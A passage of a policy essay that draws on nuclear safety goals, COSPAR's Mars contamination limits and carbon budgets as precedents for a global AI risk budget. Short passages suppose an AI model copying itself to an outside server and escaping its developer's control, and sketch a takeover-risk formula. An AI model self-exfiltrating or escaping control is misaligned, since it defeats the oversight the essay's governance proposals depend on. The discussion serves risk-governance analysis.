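In March 2026, the NRC published Part 53, a new licensing route that gives probabilistic risk assessment a larger role. Companies can still use the older routes (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). Under Part 53, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. They must also meet a fixed radiation dose limit of 25 rem over two hours at the plant's boundary in accidents the plant is designed to withstand (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New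 Reactors*, 2026).

In July 2026, the NRC proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the numerical exposure limits (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). Edwin Lyman objected that workers and the public could then receive higher doses to save the industry money (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, 2026). The proposal concerns radiation doses rather than the probability of accidents, but Lyman's objection would apply to any limit that operators are allowed to reach.

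The NRC also announced in November that the advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals would focus on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would make better use of the committee's expertise. The change also leaves more routine review to the agency itself, which is under pressure to license reactors faster.

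### The total across all reactors

The world has roughly 440 reactors. If each had exactly a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage each year, they would average 0.044 such accidents a year, or about one every 23 years. If accidents were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 4.3% in a given year and about 96% over the 75-year period used earlier for AI.

| Target | Limit per reactor-year | Annual probability across 440 reactors |
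|---|---|---|
| Core damage (US) | 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% |
| Large early release (US) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.44% |
| Large release (US, 1986 proposal) | 1 in 1 million | 0.044% |
| Large release (British design objective) | 1 in 10 million | 0.0044% |

These totals are illustrative, since American and British targets do not bind other countries and many reactors are safer than the targets require. But if the number of reactors doubled, the total risk could nearly double without any plant exceeding its limit. The American health objectives limit the risk to each person, however many people live nearby, so they do not cap the number of deaths from even a single plant.

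The core damage figure goes back to a 1981 proposal by the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group. The group chose 1 in 10,000 so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen once every several decades across the whole expected fleet. The regulators adopted a limit for each reactor but did not cap the number of reactors.

Britain briefly had something closer to a budget. In 1988, HSE concluded that one considerable accident per 10,000 years from a whole program of modern reactors would be just tolerable. It meant an accident that would eventually kill 100 to 1,000 people. If 20 reactors shared that limit equally, each could have a 1 in 200,000 chance of such an accident per year. With 40 reactors, the limit for each would be 1 in 400,000.

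HSE abandoned this limit in its 1992 revision and went back to a limit for each plant. It accepted that there must be some maximum tolerable number of reactors but thought it difficult or impossible to specify. Nobody knew how risky future designs would be, competing companies would propose stations one at a time, and the acceptable total depended on how much society valued nuclear power. HSE had also excluded French reactors from its calculations, although an accident at some of them could affect southern England.

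All of these difficulties would affect an AI budget, probably more severely. The order of proposals should be the easiest to handle, because a regulator could keep a register and subtract each approved project's risk from the budget. Foreign risks are harder, and they are a reason to make the budget global, since a country that limited only its own developers would still be exposed to risks from developers elsewhere.

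Regulators have had more success dividing risk within a plant. In 1985, the American advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective. HSE set a target of 1 in a million a year for one class of serious release and allowed no single sequence of faults more than a tenth of that. A plant has one operator, who can reduce one risk to allow more of another, whereas AI developers would have to agree with their rivals on how to divide the risk.

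### Predicted and observed accidents

Commercial reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, three accidents have severely damaged the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. This is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents would be two and the chance of three or more would be about 32%, so the record is consistent with that rate. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 fits less well, because the chance of three or more would be about 8%. Counting damaged cores instead of accidents gives a higher rate, but one tsunami struck all three at Fukushima, so they were not independent. Analysts who also count smaller fuel melts, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France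 in 1969 and 1980, get a higher rate too.

Even this much experience leaves the true rate uncertain. With three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one accident per 32,000 reactor-years to one per 2,300. American reactors have had no core damage accident in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1986. But a fleet exactly at the target rate would have had a 67% chance of the same record, and a fleet at five times that rate would have had a 14% chance.

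The accidents also showed that multiplying the failure rates of separate components gives a poor estimate of the probability of an accident when a single mistake or natural disaster can defeat several safeguards together. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and turned off emergency cooling that would have protected the core. At Chernobyl, operators disabled one safety system after another to run a test. The tsunami at Fukushima knocked out power to several reactors at once.

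### What made the goals usable

Nuclear engineers could compare their estimates with the goals because they had data on components and a design that showed how the components worked together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers have neither. They train a model rather than assembling it from parts with known failure rates, and they cannot fully explain how it works. HSE had a milder version of this problem with ordinary software. In 1992 it concluded that the lowest failure rate anyone could justifiably claim for a reactor's safety software was about 1 in 10,000 attempts, so it insisted on a simpler backup that did not use a computer. Nobody has demonstrated a backup with a known failure rate for an AI system that is trying to escape control.

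Near misses gave engineers a second source of evidence. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back emergency cooling after misreading their instruments. They recovered in time, but word of the incident did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who made a similar mistake 18 months later. The NRC has since run a program that estimates how likely each reported incident was to lead to core damage. AI has incident reports, including those that California's SB 53 requires, but no comparable way to turn them into probabilities. If a model copies itself to an outside server and its developer deletes the copy, analysts need to know how many other safeguards could still have prevented a catastrophe, and how likely each was to fail.

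The NRC can also refuse to license a reactor or order one to shut down. American developers don't need a comparable license to train or release a frontier model, and the White House's agreements with them are voluntary. China requires a government review before companies offer generative AI to the public, but the review mostly concerns content. An AI budget would need a regulator that could stop a project for exceeding its share.

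Fixed engineering rules have also mattered, because they protect the public even if the probability estimates are wrong. American reactors must have conservative designs, containment and emergency plans whatever their calculated risk. Touzet and colleagues found a similar combination of fixed requirements and probability estimates in all five industries they examined. Capability thresholds are a weaker version of this combination for AI. Koessler and colleagues would base them partly on risk estimates, much as the NRC uses its safety goals to judge its regulations. Engineers can calculate the pressure a containment wall will withstand, but AI developers have no equivalent calculation for most safeguards. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be verified.

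Nuclear limits also had some public legitimacy. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that broad democratic deliberation produced America's safety thresholds, while AI companies are now setting their own. The contrast is fair but somewhat overstated, since experts and industry groups shaped the core damage figure before the public commented on it. Britain's public inquiries may be a better model for deciding how much AI risk to accept.

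Reactors also have the advantage over AI of changing slowly. A reactor may run for 60 years, so data from its first decades still help engineers assess it later. AI developers replace their models within months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to the next.

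## The Mars contamination limit that was divided among states

From the late 1960s until 1984, an international scientific body limited the total probability that spacecraft would contaminate Mars with microbes from Earth, and divided that probability among states. The limit was 1 in 1,000 for the whole period in which scientists expected to search the planet for life. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries together received 1.2 in 10,000. This is the closest precedent for an AI probability budget, although exceeding the limit would have damaged science rather than killed anyone.

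The International Council of Scientific Unions founded the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) in 1958. Biologists feared that microbes from a spacecraft could multiply on Mars and destroy or disguise any native life before anyone could study it.

### From sterilising everything to a probability

NASA ruled in 1959 that it would sterilise any payload that might hit another world. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a history of these efforts, explains that the rule failed because conditions harsh enough to kill every microbe would also have wrecked the equipment. In 1962, L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a spacecraft to about 1 in 10,000. A NASA conference adopted that figure as its goal, so the first goal was based on what engineers could achieve rather than on how much risk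 to Mars anyone thought acceptable.

COSPAR used the same figure in a 1964 resolution, which Stabekis (2017) reproduces in *COSPAR Policy Development Process*. The resolution limited the chance of a single live microbe aboard a lander to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of an unsterilised flyby or orbiter accidentally hitting a planet to 3 in 100,000. These limits applied to each spacecraft, so total risk rose with the number of missions, just as it could rise with the number of reactors under the targets for individual reactors.

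A COSPAR panel proposed a cap on the total probability of contaminating a planet in 1966, and COSPAR accepted it in 1969. The parties had to keep this probability to 1 in 1,000 during a "period of biological exploration", which COSPAR assumed would last 20 years and end in 1988. COSPAR also assumed there would be 100 missions to or near the planets. If all 100 had gone to Mars and shared the limit equally, each could have carried a risk of up to 1 in 100,000.

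### National shares and NASA's account

The division was simple because only the two superpowers were sending spacecraft to the planets. Each received 44% of the limit, and the remaining 12% was a shared reserve for all other countries.

NASA then divided the American share among its missions. Its Planetary Quarantine Officer set a ceiling for each mission based on its type and how many similar ones NASA expected to fly. Each project had to show by calculation that it would stay below its ceiling. According to Hall in *Planetary Quarantine*, NASA generally gave larger allotments to flybys and orbiters than to landers. A flyby with a high ceiling could rely on accurate steering to miss the planet, without the expensive decontamination that a lander needed.

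A contractor, Exotech Systems, updated the estimated probability that past missions had contaminated each planet and recalculated the probability of contamination allowed for planned missions. The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, first received an allowance of 7.2 in 100,000 each. NASA later raised this to 2 in 10,000 for the pair, or 45% of the American share, because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had gone well.

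The ceilings that Hall lists for eight American missions to Mars, from Mariner 3 to the second Viking, add up to about 4.9 in 10,000, more than the whole American share. The United States may still have stayed within its share, because a mission could turn out to have used much less than its ceiling. Mariner 8, for example, fell into the Atlantic soon after launch and could not have contaminated Mars.

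But NASA restored part of its budget when missions ended well. The commenter on the risk contracts proposal thought any budget must replenish. With NASA's rule, the recorded risk could stay below the limit while the total risk over many missions exceeded it. An AI budget with this rule would let a state recover its share after every dangerous experiment that ended without a disaster.

COSPAR had little power to enforce the shares. It asked members to report their sterilisation procedures and calculations, but they could do so up to six months after launch. In *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, Tennen describes the limits as scientific self-regulation without the force of law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds, but it sets no numerical limit, so neither superpower could use it to hold the other to 4.4 in 10,000.

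### The formula

To estimate a mission's risk, engineers multiplied the number of microbes on the spacecraft by the chance that each would get through every step to contamination. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, a chapter of a 2006 report, gives the terms:

P = N × R × S × I × L × G

- N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
- R is the fraction that survive sterilisation.
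- S is the chance that a microbe survives the flight and the entry to the planet.
- I is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, which is close to 1 for a lander.
- L is the chance that the spacecraft releases the microbe.
- G is the chance that a released microbe grows on Mars.

Engineers could test most of these. To learn whether microbes survive in rocket exhaust, they injected microbes into engines, fired the engines into a chamber and counted the survivors. To simulate micrometeoroids, they shot tiny particles at 30,000 feet per second into contaminated spacecraft materials. Boeing shattered and sandblasted contaminated pellets to see how many microbes would escape after a landing.

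Researchers tried to measure G, the probability that a microbe released on Mars would grow there, by growing microbes in simulated Martian conditions. The results were inconclusive because nobody knew whether Mars had any liquid water where a microbe might land, so experts had to estimate G by judgment. Their estimate determined how thoroughly engineers had to sterilise the spacecraft. If a lander's contamination limit is 1 in 10,000, the average number of live microbes it may release is 1 in 10,000 divided by G.

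| Estimate of G | Source of the estimate | Live microbes a lander may release, on average |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Jaffe, 1962 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | American advisers in 1970, according to Hall | 1 |
| 1 in a million | NASA, for Viking | 100 |
| 3 in a billion | American advisers in 1970, according to Meltzer | 33,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | American advisers in 1978, for most of the Martian surface | 1 million |

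The advisers were the Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences. The two accounts of its 1970 advice differ by a factor of more than 30,000, perhaps because one requires only that microbes grow at the landing site, while the other requires that they also spread.

These differences affected how long a spacecraft had to be heated. NASA sterilised each Viking lander with dry heat, after choosing or developing about 61,000 parts that could withstand it. Meltzer reports that estimates of the number of microbes in such a lander ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion, and that this range changed the heating time by more than 20 hours. Each tenfold reduction in microbes therefore took about five hours. Lowering G by the same factor of 10,000, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 billion, would also have saved more than 20 hours. The heat probably also caused faults in the instruments that both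 landers used to look for organic compounds, although the faults did little harm to the search for life.

### How the 1978 estimate changed the requirements

Estimates of G varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, and the National Academies found little scientific basis for any of them. Still, the estimates fell because spacecraft had shown Mars to be much more hostile to life than biologists had hoped. The Viking landers found no liquid water and no organic matter, and the soil seemed to contain a strong oxidant that would destroy organic compounds.

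In response, the Space Science Board's committee on planetary biology revised G, the chance of growth, in 1978. It set G below 1 in 10 billion for the top six centimeters of soil outside the polar regions, below 1 in 100 million deeper down, and below 1 in 10 million for the polar caps. Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981) calculated in *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* that a typical spacecraft would still need active methods such as heat if G was 1 in a billion or more, but that assembly in a clean room would generally be enough at 1 in 10 billion. Spacecraft therefore no longer needed heat sterilisation to land on most of the Martian surface, although COSPAR had not changed the limit of 1 in 1,000.

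The committee disliked the exercise and wrote that "the assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate." It considered the chance of growth on the outer planets to be nil, but NASA's procedure required a number, so the committee gave less than 1 in 100 trillion. With that value in the formula, a spacecraft could carry a hundred times the usual number of microbes and still pass, so the calculation had become a way to express a decision the experts had already made.

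### An error in the formula

The formula also treated each microbe's fate as independent of the others', a flaw that better estimates of G would not have fixed. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, Harrison and North (1973) point out that every microbe's chance of survival depends on the same unknown, whether Mars can support life from Earth. If the first thousand microbes die, the next one is more likely to die too.

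Suppose that G is 1 in 10,000 and a lander releases 100 live microbes. The formula gives a 1% chance of contamination. But G might be 1 in 10,000 because experts think there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that Mars is hospitable everywhere. If it isn't, they think, nothing from Earth can grow there. In that case, the chance of contamination is 1 in 10,000 whether the lander releases one microbe or a million. Harrison and North thought the truth lay between these extremes.

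They also doubted that experts could judge such small probabilities directly. Someone who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance should prefer to bet on a royal flush in poker, which is slightly more likely, but might not. They recommended splitting the question into parts that experts could judge more easily, such as where the spacecraft would land and whether there was water nearby. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* presented a more detailed model, which calculated growth separately for each way a microbe could escape. It estimated the risk from each Viking lander at 6 in a million, about a seventeenth of the final allowance.

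The dependence between microbes also affects the division of the limit among states. If Mars is either hospitable everywhere or hostile everywhere, the first lander to release live microbes creates nearly all of the risk, and a second state's lander adds almost nothing. The sum of the national shares then overstates the total risk. This error is on the safe side, but each state has to count the same uncertainty against its own share.

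### Why COSPAR replaced the scheme

Barengoltz and colleagues argued that the probability calculation was no longer useful. G was the least certain term in the formula and dominated the result. A mission's allowance depended on how many later missions NASA expected, and NASA had postponed its next Mars missions to the 1990s. Each new project had to negotiate its own requirements and often asked for waivers.

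NASA proposed a replacement in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. The new policy sorted missions into five categories by their destination and what they would do there. A mission to Mercury had no requirements. A Mars orbiter needed precautions such as a clean room and a trajectory that avoided accidental impact, while a Mars lander also needed microbe counts and sometimes partial sterilisation. The fifth category covered missions that would bring samples back to Earth. The policy statement no longer included the cap on the total or the national shares.

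The change made the rules easier to follow, but the new standards again applied to each mission separately, so they did not limit the total risk of contamination across all missions as the 1969 limit had.

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, supported the change in 1992. *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, a chapter of the Council's review, called estimating the potential for contamination "difficult if not impossible" and recommended abandoning the calculation. To demonstrate the problem, the reviewers multiplied plausible values for survival, release and growth and got a risk of about 1 in 100 trillion per microbe. At that risk, a spacecraft could carry 100 billion microbes to Mars and still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. The reviewers thought a product of so many uncertain numbers was unlikely to mean anything, and they did not take the result as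 permission to send a dirty spacecraft.

*Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission* reports that a 1991 workshop concluded almost unanimously that the 1978 estimates of the probability that microbes would grow on Mars were either right or too high. Experts can therefore agree that a risk is very small without being able to give a number precise enough to divide among states.

In 2002, COSPAR introduced strict sterilisation for landers entering "special regions" of Mars, where microbes from Earth might be able to grow. Even the count of microbes on the spacecraft, which had seemed one of the measurable terms, turned out to be doubtful. The National Academies noted in 2006 that standard laboratory cultures can miss as many as 99% of the microbes in a population.

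### Where probability limits survive

COSPAR still uses probabilities in some places. COSPAR (2026) describes its current policy as voluntary and not legally binding, and the main numerical limits are these:

| What the limit covers | Maximum probability | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination of a planetary body, where no other number applies | 1 in 1,000 | Usually at least 50 years |
| Live microbes reaching a warm enough part of an icy world, such as Europa | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
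| A Mars orbiter or flyby hitting Mars | 1 in 100, then 5 in 100 | First 20 years after launch, then the next 30 |
| Part of a launch vehicle hitting Mars | 1 in 10,000 | 50 years |

Most of these limits depend on things engineers can calculate. For example, they can estimate whether an orbiter will hit Mars from the laws of motion and the spacecraft's reliability. For icy worlds, "warm enough" means above −28°C, because no known organism from Earth reproduces below that temperature. If a mission can show that no part of the spacecraft is likely to reach such a place within the period, it can avoid most of the requirements without estimating G. A study for a mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede did this by calculating that material would take at least 7,000 years to sink to warmer ice.

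For Mars landers, COSPAR mostly uses a count instead of a probability. An ordinary lander may carry no more than 300 bacterial spores per square meter of surface, a limit derived from the old probability calculations. Inspectors can check it without judging whether the spores would grow, just as a regulator can test whether an AI model has a dangerous ability without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

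The 50-year period for Mars restarts with each launch, so the limit no longer caps the total risk of contamination over a fixed time. The 1,000-year period for icy worlds runs from the beginning of this century, so that limit is closer to a cumulative one.

### The comparison with AI

The political conditions for the Mars limit were unusually good. Two governments ran almost all of the missions, each could give orders to its own engineers, and launches to Mars were hard to hide. The superpowers competed for prestige, but no company stood to make billions by landing first. Both governments also had a scientific reason to comply, since contamination would have spoiled their own search for life. The estimated risks for Viking were far below its allowance, so the United States had little reason to fight over its share.

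An AI budget would have to cover private companies that compete for customers and investment, and dangerous work can take place inside a data center, with no launch for other states to see. The stakes would also make states less willing to accept one another's calculations. COSPAR's equal split between the superpowers shows that rivals can agree to divide a permitted probability when the limit burdens them little. It is weak evidence about how they would divide a limit that slowed their AI industries.

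The technical problem is much closer to the Mars one. A comparable formula for AI takeover might multiply the number of capable systems by the chance that each has dangerous aims, the chance that it escapes its developer's control and the chance that it then succeeds. Developers can gather some evidence on the earlier steps by testing models, but nobody can safely run a full test of the last one. If competent experts put the chance of success anywhere between 1 in 2 and 1 in 10,000, the number of systems allowed under the same limit would vary by a factor of 5,000.

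This would also give developers a strong incentive to argue about the estimate. Persuading a regulator to lower the estimated chance of success tenfold would help a company stay within its limit as much as making its systems ten times less likely to escape, and would probably cost much less. NASA had a milder version of this incentive, because a lower value for G meant fewer hours of heating, but the main estimates came from outside scientists who had no product to sell.

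The error that Harrison and North found would also matter for AI, because companies that train their models by similar methods may share the same flaws. A regulator that summed the companies' risks might forbid a fifth project that added little to the danger from the first four.

AI is harder in one respect, because evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. Mars stayed the same while scientists studied it, so each mission improved the estimate for the next. The estimate for Mars also happened to fall, which loosened the requirements on later missions. If an estimate for AI rose a hundredfold after states had used most of their shares, they would already be far over the limit. The systems would be in use, and copies of some could not be recalled.

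## How carbon budgets are estimated and revised

Climate scientists have estimated and revised a global carbon budget since 2013. At the start of 2026, the remaining budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C was 130 billion tonnes of CO2, down from 500 billion at the start of 2020. Emissions over those six years accounted for about two-thirds of the drop, and changes in the estimate accounted for the rest. Reviewers of an AI budget would also have to separate the risk the world had already taken from changes in how they estimated it.

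### Why one number can describe what is left

Warming is nearly proportional to the total CO2 that people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that each trillion tonnes causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) estimates that people emitted about 2.8 trillion tonnes between 1850 and 2025, which implies about 1.25°C of warming from CO2 alone. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all human influences together had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025.

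Warming rises almost linearly with cumulative CO2 emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, since the CO2 already there absorbs much of the radiation it could block. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and land take up a smaller share of each tonne, so more of it stays in the air. It therefore makes little difference when or where somebody burns a tonne of coal, so scientists don't need a separate budget for every possible schedule of emissions.

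### The equation

To calculate the budget, scientists work out how much warming is still available for CO2, convert it into tonnes, and subtract what the warming figures leave out:

B = (T − H − N − Z) / K − F − E

- B is the remaining carbon budget.
- T is the temperature limit, measured from the average for 1850–1900.
- H is the warming that people have already caused.
- N is the further warming expected from everything except CO2, such as methane.
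- Z is the warming expected from past CO2 after emissions stop.
- K is the warming per tonne of CO2.
- F is an allowance for neglected feedbacks, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost.
- E is the CO2 emitted since the date to which H applies.

The last term corrects for averaging past warming over a decade. Forster and colleagues use 1.24°C for 2016–2025, which describes the middle of that decade, so they subtract the 213 billion tonnes emitted in its second half. They expect another 0.10°C from other pollutants and take Z as zero. That leaves 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C for CO2. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, 0.16°C allows 356 billion tonnes. Subtracting 213 billion for recent emissions and 7 billion for feedbacks leaves 136 billion. The published figure is 130 billion, and the difference probably comes from rounding the inputs.

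The term for other pollutants depends on assumptions about future policy. Methane warms the planet, while sulphate particles from burning coal and oil cool it by reflecting sunlight. Ending fossil fuel use removes this cooling. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about half, nitrous oxide by 20% and sulphur dioxide by 80%. The CO2 budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how well governments cut these other emissions. A government that does nothing about methane therefore reduces the CO2 budget left for every country.

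### What each revision changed

To separate the effect of emissions from that of re-estimation, one can subtract the world's emissions since the previous budget from that budget and compare the result with the new figure. The table does this for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, using rounded emissions. The Indicators of Global Climate Change are annual updates that follow the IPCC's methods.

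| Estimate | Starts in | Budget (billion tonnes) | Emitted since previous estimate | Change from re-estimation | Main term that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC fifth report, 2013–14 | 2011 | 550 | | | |
| IPCC special report, 2018 | 2018 | 580 | 290 | +320 | Past warming |
| IPCC sixth report, 2021 | 2020 | 500 | 80 | 0 | Several, offsetting |
| Indicators, 2023 | 2023 | 250 | 120 | −130 | Other pollutants |
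| Indicators, 2024 | 2024 | 200 | 40 | −10 | None by much |
| Indicators, 2025 | 2025 | 130 | 40 | −30 | Past warming |
| Indicators, 2026 | 2026 | 130 | 40 | +40 | Past warming |

The largest revision, in 2018, raised the budget by almost eight years of emissions. The fifth report had taken its budgets directly from climate models, which on average had simulated more warming for a given amount of past emissions than had occurred. The 2018 report started from observed warming and used models only to project further warming. The meaning of the percentages also changed. In the fifth report, "50%" meant that half of the model runs stayed below the limit, whereas later reports derive the percentage from a probability distribution for the warming per tonne.

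Even the amount of observed warming depends on how global temperature is defined. The 2018 report gave a second budget of 770 billion tonnes, using a temperature record that combines air temperatures over land with water temperatures at the sea surface. That record showed about 0.1°C less warming than air temperatures alone, which made the budget 190 billion tonnes larger, a difference greater than the whole budget today.

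The IPCC's sixth report, in its *Summary for Policymakers*, gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, almost exactly what the 2018 estimate implied after two years of emissions. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, described the two sets of estimates as very similar and both as a significant update on the fifth report. The IPCC had nevertheless brought feedbacks into the main figure and narrowed the likely range for the warming per tonne. The narrower range made more difference to the budget for a two-in-three chance. The 2018 report had allowed 420 billion tonnes, which emissions should have reduced to about 340 billion by 2020, but the sixth report allowed 400 billion.

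The downward revision after 2021 came mainly from aerosols, the reflective particles that cool the planet. An updated version of MAGICC, a simplified climate model, gave them a larger cooling effect, so their disappearance would add more warming. Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues examined this update in detail in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*. The IPCC had already noted in a later volume of its sixth report that the update cut the 1.5°C budget by about 100 billion tonnes, or a fifth, but Lamboll and colleagues point out that it did not tabulate new values. The IPCC's official table still gives 500 billion tonnes, and the next full assessment is about two years away.

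The two most recent revisions nearly cancelled each other. Friedlingstein subtracted a year's emissions from the June 2025 estimate and got 90 billion tonnes for January 2026. Forster and colleagues redid the calculation in June 2026 and got 130 billion, the same as a year earlier. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, a public dashboard, explains that estimated human-caused warming had risen less than expected. Comparing only the two June estimates could give the false impression that the world emitted nothing in 2025, when it emitted 42 billion tonnes.

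Forster and colleagues also explain the whole fall of 370 billion tonnes since the sixth report. Emissions account for about 250 billion, the new treatment of aerosols for 100 billion, a newer set of scenarios for 10 billion, and higher past warming for most of the rest. They can do this because the equation has not changed, so they know how a new value for one term affects the total.

### How small errors become large

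Dividing an error in any of the temperature terms by K gives the resulting error in the budget. If past warming is 0.05°C higher than scientists think, the budget shrinks by 0.05/0.45 trillion tonnes, or 111 billion. That would leave about 20 billion of the 130 billion tonnes, less than six months of emissions. An error of the same size in the other direction would nearly double the budget.

Forster and colleagues estimate past warming at 1.24°C, with a range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C. If the other terms stay the same, the remaining budget would be about 670 billion tonnes at the low end of that range, while at the high end the world would already have exceeded its budget by about 440 billion. The published figure has changed much less than this because each update applies similar methods to similar data. A stable estimate can still be wrong. Similarly, if the same people used the same model to estimate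 AI risk two years in a row, agreement between the two estimates would be weak evidence of accuracy.

Warming after emissions stop could matter as much. Models disagree about whether temperatures would then rise or fall slightly, and a central estimate is no change. If the planet then warmed by another 0.1°C, the budget would shrink by 222 billion tonnes and the even-chance budget would already be gone. If the world had emitted 5% more since the start of 2021 than scientists think, the budget would fall by only 11 billion tonnes.

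These errors look so large because little of the 1.5°C budget is left. A shift of 111 billion tonnes is 85% of the remaining budget for 1.5°C but only 11% of the 1,050 billion tonnes remaining for 2°C. Even the 2018 revision was only about a tenth of the roughly 2.9 trillion tonnes, including past emissions, that the world can emit in total while staying below 1.5°C.

As with a carbon budget, a small revision to the estimate of past AI risk could greatly change how much of a cumulative limit remains. Suppose the limit is 1%, and reviewers think the world has already run a risk of 0.9%, leaving about 0.1%. If they then lower their estimate of past risk to 0.8%, the remaining budget doubles, although the estimate has fallen by only a ninth. The parties would therefore have more to gain from disputing the method as the budget ran down.

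### The probability inside every carbon budget

There is no carbon budget for 1.5°C as such. There is one for each chance of staying below it, and somebody has to choose the chance. Forster and colleagues give these budgets from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes:

| Temperature limit | 17% chance | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 340 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.7°C | 930 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
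| 2.0°C | 1,800 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

The differences across each row come from uncertainty in warming per tonne. At the top of the IPCC's likely range, 0.63°C per trillion tonnes, the available 0.16°C allows 254 billion tonnes instead of 356 billion. Subtracting the same 220 billion for emissions and feedbacks leaves 34 billion, close to the published 30 billion for an 83% chance.

Raising the chance of staying within 1.5°C from 50% to 83% shrinks the carbon budget by more than three-quarters. The choice between the two depends on how much risk governments will accept, so measurement can't settle it, and governments have never agreed on an answer. The Paris Agreement commits them to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C, but it doesn't attach a probability to either goal. News reports usually quote the 50% figure, so the best-known carbon budget leaves an even chance of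 exceeding 1.5°C even if the world stays within it.

An AI budget would probably use much lower probabilities of failure than carbon budgets do. A limit of 1% means a 99% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. If the uncertainty in warming per tonne follows a bell curve that matches the IPCC's range, there is a 99% chance that warming is below about 0.89°C per trillion tonnes. At that rate, the 0.16°C allows 180 billion tonnes, which is 40 billion less than the 220 billion to be subtracted. The world has therefore already exceeded its 1.5°C budget under a 1% limit, the kind of standard many people would want for AI.

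The percentages also cover only the uncertainty in warming per tonne. They are calculated as if the central estimates of past warming, the effects of other pollutants and warming after emissions stop were correct. This causes limited error at 50%, since errors in either direction partly balance, but it makes the budgets for higher probabilities of staying within the limit too large. When Forster and colleagues include more of the uncertainties, some of the budgets for low temperature limits at high probabilities become negative. For AI, the high probabilities are the ones that matter, and an estimate that left out the least understood uncertainties could make a project look acceptable when it was not.

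### What happens as the budget runs out

In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the remaining 1.5°C budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions. The project, an international network of scientists who track CO2, expected fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but total emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, to reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

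Its budget is larger than the 130 billion tonnes published in June, even though it came out five months later. Friedlingstein, who leads the project's annual report, described the method used the year before. The team carried the IPCC's official estimate forward to January 2026, which gave 250 billion tonnes, did the same with the 2025 Indicators, which gave 90 billion, and averaged the two to get 170 billion. For January 2027, the same procedure would average about 207 billion and 87 billion to get 147 billion, which is consistent with the published 150 billion. The average is a compromise between an older method and a newer one, not the result of a climate calculation.

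The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that exceeding 1.5°C is "imminent and unavoidable". According to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*, a UNEP report the month before was the first in which the agency called staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely. The remaining budget is still positive because it measures how much could be emitted without exceeding the limit, while UNEP was judging what governments and industries can do. To stay within the budget of 130 billion tonnes, the world would have to cut emissions in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero in about six years. Countries' new pledges would reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 11% to 15% by 2035.

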